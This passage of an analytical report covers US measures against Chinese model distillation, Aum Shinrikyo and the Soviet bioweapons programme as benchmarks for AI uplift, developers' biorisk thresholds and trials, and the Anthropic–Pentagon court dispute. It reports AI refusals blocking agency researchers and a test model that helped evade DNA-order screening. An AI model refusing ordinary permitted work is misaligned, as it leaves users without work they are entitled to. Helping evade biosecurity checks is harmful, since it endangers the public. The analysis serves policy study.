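Washington does not need to attribute the copying to China to punish the companies. A state may refuse to trade with a foreign company for almost any reason that its treaties allow. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List, which bars others from supplying it with American technology without a licence. To do so, the department needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. It listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

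The advisory did not quickly change that. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article from mid-October, found that Washington had put no company on the list over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, was still urging such sanctions and the passage of a bill against model theft. No public sanctions or criminal charges over distillation seem to have followed by early December. Prosecutors would face the doubt about trade secrets, and defendants in China would be out of reach. American law has a separate offence of stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor could prove it without showing that the government had given an order, because the offence depends on what the thief knew or intended.

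The government instead restricted access to chips. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled any models. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

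The Reuters report also contains the best new evidence of how much the companies had relied on distillation. One source said better safeguards at the American developers had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Both companies were losing access to chips at the same time, and the sources were anonymous, so the size of the effect is uncertain. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's.

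## Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Chinese developers had money, engineers and a government that could protect them if it chose to. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, had money and educated recruits but no government behind it. The Soviet Union pursued biological weapons for more than sixty years with the full powers of a state. Comparing Aum with the Soviet programme gives some idea of what a rich private group cannot buy, and so of what an AI model would have to supply instead.

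### A sect with its own laboratories

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and perhaps 30,000 in Russia. More than a thousand Japanese members had left their families to live in its communes, usually handing over their savings. The sect ran shops and restaurants, and estimates of its assets went as high as $1 billion, which equals the budget RAND assigns to an operation in its highest grade. Its recruits included graduates in physics, chemistry and medicine from good universities.

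Asahara turned to weapons around 1990, when he and 24 other members ran for parliament and all lost. He put Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, in charge of the biological work. Endo and a few helpers worked on it intermittently for about five years. Members released what they had made at several places in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered and concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect.

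The chemical work went further. Its leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in the subject. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land case against the sect, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of illness. Members had made the Tokyo sarin in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and its poor quality probably saved many lives.

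Tokyo registered Aum as a religious corporation in 1989, which brought tax breaks and made the police slow to investigate. That protection ended when the sect became an obvious danger. Police raided its compounds two days after the subway attack, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara, Endo, Tsuchiya and ten others.

### A state programme under civilian cover

The Soviet armed forces began work on biological weapons in the late 1920s, and the programme lasted until at least 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it and ordered it to stop. It grew most after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, to run secret military research. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that about 60,000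 people worked on the whole programme at its peak, in dozens of institutes, factories and test sites. That is six times Aum's entire Japanese membership, though the figure depends largely on the memories of former officials and includes many people who were not scientists.

Keeping a programme of this size secret required the powers of a state. The Soviet government could close towns to visitors, assign graduates to institutes and imprison people who talked. Western intelligence services had little idea how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

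Both organisations had accidents that nearly exposed them, but Aum's came out much sooner. In April 1979 a leak from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The KGB removed hospital records and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which remained the official explanation for thirteen years, until 1992. In July 1994 people living near Aum's main compound complained of fumes. The police took soil samples, and about six months after the complaints, on 1 January 1995, a national newspaper reported that they had found traces of sarin there.

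### Skill that is hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, thinks the main obstacle to making biological weapons is knowledge rather than money or materials. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

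People learn tacit knowledge from each other, so its spread depends on how an organisation treats its staff. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme's success depends on how it divides the work, who manages it and whether its staff can learn from each other. She finds that these factors held back small programmes, such as Aum's and South Africa's, as well as large ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse because people who may not discuss their work cannot easily teach it.

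Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues reached a similar view of Aum after interviewing its leading members, some of whom were on death row at the time (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the sect's difficulties with both chemical and biological weapons. When the first edition appeared, Danzig said that for biological work "you need to have a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). That would explain why Aum's chemical programme got further than its biological one, even though both had the same leader and funding and had to evade much the same police.

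Aum also had an unusual chance to hire people who already had the skill. It was recruiting in Russia in the early 1990s, when the Soviet programme was collapsing and many weapons scientists were going unpaid. There is no good public evidence that any of the programme's biologists joined Aum.

The Soviet Union had the specialists but still struggled to produce biological weapons. In the early 1980s, a new plant in Kazakhstan received experienced staff and written procedures for a weapon already made at a site in Russia, yet it took several more years to produce the same weapon. Officials kept institutes apart for secrecy, so researchers could not learn from colleagues working on related problems. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, had also set Soviet biology back a generation. Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws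 on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and finds that such programmes rarely achieve what their founders expected, however much they spend.

The Soviet programme did produce weapons, though nobody knows how well they would have worked in a war. It differed from Aum more in its ability to survive mistakes than in how well it avoided them. It had decades to work, and no police force was trying to shut it down.

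### Whether Aum simply blundered

A good objection to drawing lessons from Aum is that it failed through its own mistakes. Asahara promoted people for loyalty, and Endo was not an expert in the work he was assigned. The sect pursued many exotic weapons at once and dropped projects when Asahara lost interest. Members had reason to fear bringing him bad news, since he had ordered the killing of followers and critics. A calmer group that hired one competent specialist and left him alone might have done far better. On this view, Aum's record shows very little about what other groups could do.

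The objection is right that there are few cases. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons of this type: Aum's and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, had sent the letters by himself. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, one person succeeded where a rich organisation had failed, but he had spent decades acquiring his skill and materials in a government laboratory.

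Some of Aum's mistakes are hard for any illegal group to avoid. Such a group can't advertise for specialists or ask outside experts to check its work, and a leader who demands total obedience helps keep the secret but discourages criticism. Other mistakes, such as trusting Endo, resulted from one man's judgement. Another group could avoid those, so Aum's failure is weak evidence about what a better-run group could do.

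### How developers define dangerous help

AI developers have had to decide which of these people to worry about. Anthropic's safety policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

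OpenAI's levels for the same field are High and Critical. The table gives their definitions from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

| Level | Who would gain | What the model would make possible | Newest models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known weapons | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New weapons | Not reached |
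| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known weapons | Reached |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or anyone who can connect the model to laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process without human work | Not reached |

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, so it treats CB-1 as reached and applies the safeguards as a precaution. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what result would have changed it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 as High the same month, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. SecureBio's outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities.

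Neither company has a level for states, because the thresholds measure uplift, the amount that a model adds to what its user could already do. Aum and a defence ministry could both be the "well-resourced team" of CB-2, although the ministry would be more likely to have the specialist already. A state programme with thousands of experts may get little uplift from a model and still be far more dangerous than a novice who gets a lot.

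Legal status matters when developers decide who may use less restricted versions of their models. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, in October 2026. It runs on the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but it refused 9.4 per cent of one set of questions about biological risk, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that applicants must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and control who uses the model. Private applicants must also pass company and compliance checks, while government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefence. Aum, which bought supplies through front companies, would have tried to pass such checks. A government can apply under its own name, even if it misleads OpenAI about its purpose.

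### A trial with 153 novices

The best public test of what AI adds for beginners was run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to work through five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. The companies' usual safety filters were off.

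On the main measure, finishing all three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI were somewhat more successful at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3) and tended to get further through most of the work. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

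Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single AI model. This fits Danzig's remark about hands-on feel, because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors.

The trial's headline numbers don't rule out a real effect, because so few people finished the central tasks that chance could easily hide one. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing those tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed, almost three times as many as did.

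The trial also cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Most of the models it tested dated from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the trial did not measure how much the models would help trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Participants also worked alone, in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. An organisation like Aum would have had to build its own, but its members could have taught each other and carried on for years.

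### Teams with money and training

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. This statement is more credible because a developer has little commercial reason to say it about its own product. However, it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say whether such actors would need trained staff of their own.

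In a later test of Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

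These exercises had no comparison group working without AI, so their results depend on participants' assessments of themselves. They also ended with a written plan, and the difficulties Ouagrham-Gormley describes begin at that point. When Anthropic asked outside experts to rate Mythos 5.1 as an assistant for weapons work, the biologists gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert real time, and no expert rated it equal to a world leader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company revised its threshold for new weapons during 2026, so its verdicts on successive models may not all use exactly the same test.

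### What AI could and could not have given Aum

A current model could have explained the published science to Endo and found some of his errors. It might also have let Aum learn with less risk to its secrecy. Every specialist Aum recruited was another person who might talk, whereas any number of members can consult a model running on the group's own machines. This works best with open or stolen weights, although the safeguards on a developer's own service can have gaps. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate filters switched off and found that it rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. OpenAI corrected this before release.

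Hands-on skill is harder to supply. George Mason University (2024) summarised Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Models have improved enormously since then, but Anthropic's testers found something similar in 2026. Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans and readily corrected them when challenged, but the testers needed enough knowledge to catch its errors. Such a model could have made the planning worse in a sect where nobody dared to contradict the leader.

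Automated laboratories may eventually replace some of the people who do laboratory work. The second half of OpenAI's Critical level covers this possibility, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out by itself. The work was simulated, however, and a real group would have to own automated equipment or persuade a company to run the experiments for it.

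AI cannot give a group a state's protection from the police, but it could shorten the time the group must stay hidden. Suppose the police have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret laboratory. The laboratory then has about a 33 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years, and a 64 per cent chance for two. A model that shortened the work from five years to two would nearly double the group's chance of finishing undiscovered. The Soviet programme gained much less from speed, because the police at home worked for the same government.

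## The United States government against Anthropic

Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which had to hide its weapons work from the Japanese police, Anthropic worked openly for its government. In 2026 the two came into conflict over two limits on how the American armed forces could use Claude. Officials threatened to force the company to supply the model on their terms, then tried to exclude it from all government work. Because Anthropic sued, there is an unusually full public record of what a state can do to an AI developer within its borders.

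### The two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms of use for military customers were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision.

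For the military, these limits existed only in the contract. The department used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, on systems that Anthropic could not access. The company could not see what officers asked the model, change it after delivery or switch it off. An officer who used it to spy on Americans would have broken the contract, but Anthropic would probably never have known. Except for anything the model itself refused to do, the department already had the capability it was asking for and lacked only permission.

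In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

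An Anthropic executive made the talks harder by asking a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it. Officials later cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt whether they could depend on Claude in a war.

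### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

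Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it did not help during those months. Hegseth then issued a broader order barring any company that did business with the American military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI.

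On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed a four-page memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as a threat either. In April the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei discussed it at the White House. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department that had just blacklisted Anthropic, had begun to deploy Mythos. In September the agency was among those that accused Chinese companies of copying Claude.

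### Three powers

In its dispute with Anthropic, the United States government stopped buying from the company and forbade others to use its products. It also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, but did not do so.

| Power | What officials did | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin found the order to be unlawful retaliation, but agencies may still choose other suppliers under the ordinary rules |
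| Forbidding others to use | Hegseth barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Forbidding others to use | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from sensitive military systems under a law on "adversaries" | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Forbidding others to use | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain under a law on "any person" | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
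| Compelling supply | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act; Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences during the phase-out | Neither carried out the threat |

Hegseth's broadest order went well beyond what a customer could ask. Any customer can refuse to buy, though few are as large as the American government, and a big company can also require its suppliers by contract to avoid a product. But Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell cloud services to the American military. If they had taken the order literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military, and Anthropic could have lost the computers that run Claude. Such an order can put as much pressure on a company as direct compulsion.

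Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted soon after the post that there was no sign the department had put Hegseth's order into effect. On 26 March, Lin suspended that order, Trump's order and the designation under the law on "adversaries", but the designation under the law on "any person" stayed in force. Before the suspension, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

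### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its best-known section lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, and a company's managers can be imprisoned for up to a year. Most uses are routine, since the defence department attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of ordinary orders a year. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

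It is unclear whether Hegseth could have used the Act to get what he wanted. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms because every military customer had accepted them. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means price and payment, not what a buyer does with the goods. No court has decided this question for AI. A demand to drop the two limits would have been easier to defend than a demand to train a new model, because Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov.

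In practice, a government order can force a company to hand over a finished model, but it can't force researchers to do good work on the next one, and several competitors would have been glad to hire them.

Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two ideas aren't strictly contradictory, since a government may badly need a product whose maker it distrusts. But officials later said they feared Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, and forcing a resentful company to keep supplying models would have made tampering more likely.

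### Two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. It could challenge the use of the older one, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, in an ordinary federal court in California. Challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Both laws let the department exclude a "supply chain risk", but they define it differently.

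| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |

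The older law's wording reflects its origin. According to the legal site Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

### The California ruling

Lin held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. She reasoned that an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system acts covertly, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. A supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms, since the secretary could then apply the label to any company he found arrogant.

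The government's evidence had also shrunk. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer the government accepted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department was running it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials' remaining argument was that Anthropic's criticism in the press had made the company impossible to trust.

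That argument hurt the government because the American constitution protects criticism of officials. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. Michael's memorandum had said that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" added to the risk. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, since the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The department had also broken its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who ran research and engineering, had assessed it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

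The word "adversary" was therefore only one of several reasons for the result. Lin did not order the department to keep using Claude, and repeated that it could choose any supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's broadest claim, that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using a company's products.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing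 in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In a majority opinion joined by Rao, Judge Gregory Katsas held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. "Any person" plainly includes an honest American company, so the case depended on whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates the model by training it to refuse certain tasks. The effect on the product mattered, whatever the company's reasons. Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions" but called the manipulation a certainty rather than a risk.

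The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two main pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had raised concerns about a military operation. The department argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat.

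Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have ruled the designation unlawful. Her reading follows a common rule of interpretation, under which a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggests hostile acts. The majority could answer that the list also includes "extract data", which a company may do without malice. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that Henderson had called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

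The majority's reading of the word "person" is convincing, but its reading of "manipulate" is more doubtful because it is so broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading any of them could be a supply-chain risk whenever a secretary finds its refusals inconvenient. The reasoning also does not fit the facts well, because the two limits in dispute were contract terms, while the refusals that the majority relied on came from the model's training. Those refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

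### Where the courts really disagree

Commentators have mostly attributed the two results to differences between the two statutes, and Katsas said that both rulings could stand. The statutes explain the different definitions but not the other differences between the rulings, because the courts described nearly the same events differently.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the company's public statements and its exclusion, which it attributed to the company's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent. Each has some support. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term before Amodei made his statement of 26 February, which favours the D.C. Circuit's finding. But Michael's memorandum repeatedly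 cites the company's public statements, and a government worried only about a contract term had little reason to bar contractors from all business with the company.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin also differed on procedure. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had not given the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires, but thought the lack of notice had made no difference, since Anthropic answered later and Hegseth did not change his mind. Lin had been unwilling to assume that a hearing beforehand would have changed nothing. The D.C. Circuit also thought the war justified haste, which is harder to reconcile with the government's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months.

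### What remains of the ban

The surviving ban is much narrower than Hegseth's post of 27 February. It applies contract by contract, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. A company may not supply Claude to the department or use it to carry out a contract that includes the ban, but it can generally use Claude for its other business. Contractors only have to act when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. By 19 October, according to Steptoe, the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

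The precedent may matter more than the ban. The National Law Review warned that the department can now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) made a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, and its members would be harmed by a broad reading of the law.

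Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with California should also help Anthropic. Three cases are a small sample, though, and judges who dislike the breadth of the ruling may hesitate to overrule a defence secretary on military supplies.

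### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that a private company holds part of a power that belongs to the public if it may decide which lawful operations its product can support. Voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Missile suppliers do not reserve a say over targets. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a company taking the work but keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do.

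The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that had built its systems around Claude would be in a weak position if Anthropic later added a third limit.

This is a strong case for the government's right not to buy Claude, but a much weaker one for stopping others from buying it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied to Swingle that a department which distrusted the company could simply stop doing business with it. Amodei had offered to help with that. A supplier that states its terms in advance also doesn't take over any of the government's decisions, as long as the government can use another supplier.

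The case for the company's right to refuse depends on how much protection a limit to "lawful" use gives. It gives little against autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them. The main safeguard is a department policy that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. American agencies already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand the same data from a phone company. A model that could combine such records on millions of people might let agencies conduct mass surveillance without breaking any law. Government lawyers would also be the first to judge what was lawful, often in secret.

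A refusal can therefore add a check where the law has not caught up, putting one more obstacle in the way of a government faction that wanted to misuse AI. But the check is weaker if any capable competitor is willing to supply the government. OpenAI's deal on the evening of 27 February meant that the department could get a frontier model whatever Anthropic did. One company's refusal makes a use of AI slower and more embarrassing for the government, but preventing that use would require all the capable developers to refuse. A public that objected to private vetoes would have more reason to object to a collective refusal. Congress could settle both questions by law, which would bind the department and every supplier equally.

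### Public ownership

State ownership of the developer is another way to give elected officials control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or could protect it from Chinese spies. He suggested that the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the defence department. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for AI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

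A state project would come with the government help that RAND's highest level of security probably requires. It could also end the race between American companies, which gives each of them a reason to cut corners on safety.

The objections to nationalisation are serious. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage, since it would be too big to hide. Secrecy would also slow the work, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and many engineers would leave rather than work for the government at lower pay. Nationalisation would also remove the check that Anthropic tried to apply, because the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would become internal policy, which the next secretary could cancel without telling anyone. RAND's warning about countries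 whose intelligence services turn state power on their own people applies more strongly when the state already holds the weights.

The president probably could not nationalise a developer without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise a takeover by law, as it had before Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, but the constitution would require fair compensation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion in its public share sale. At that price, buying the company would cost about twice what the United States spends on defence in a year.

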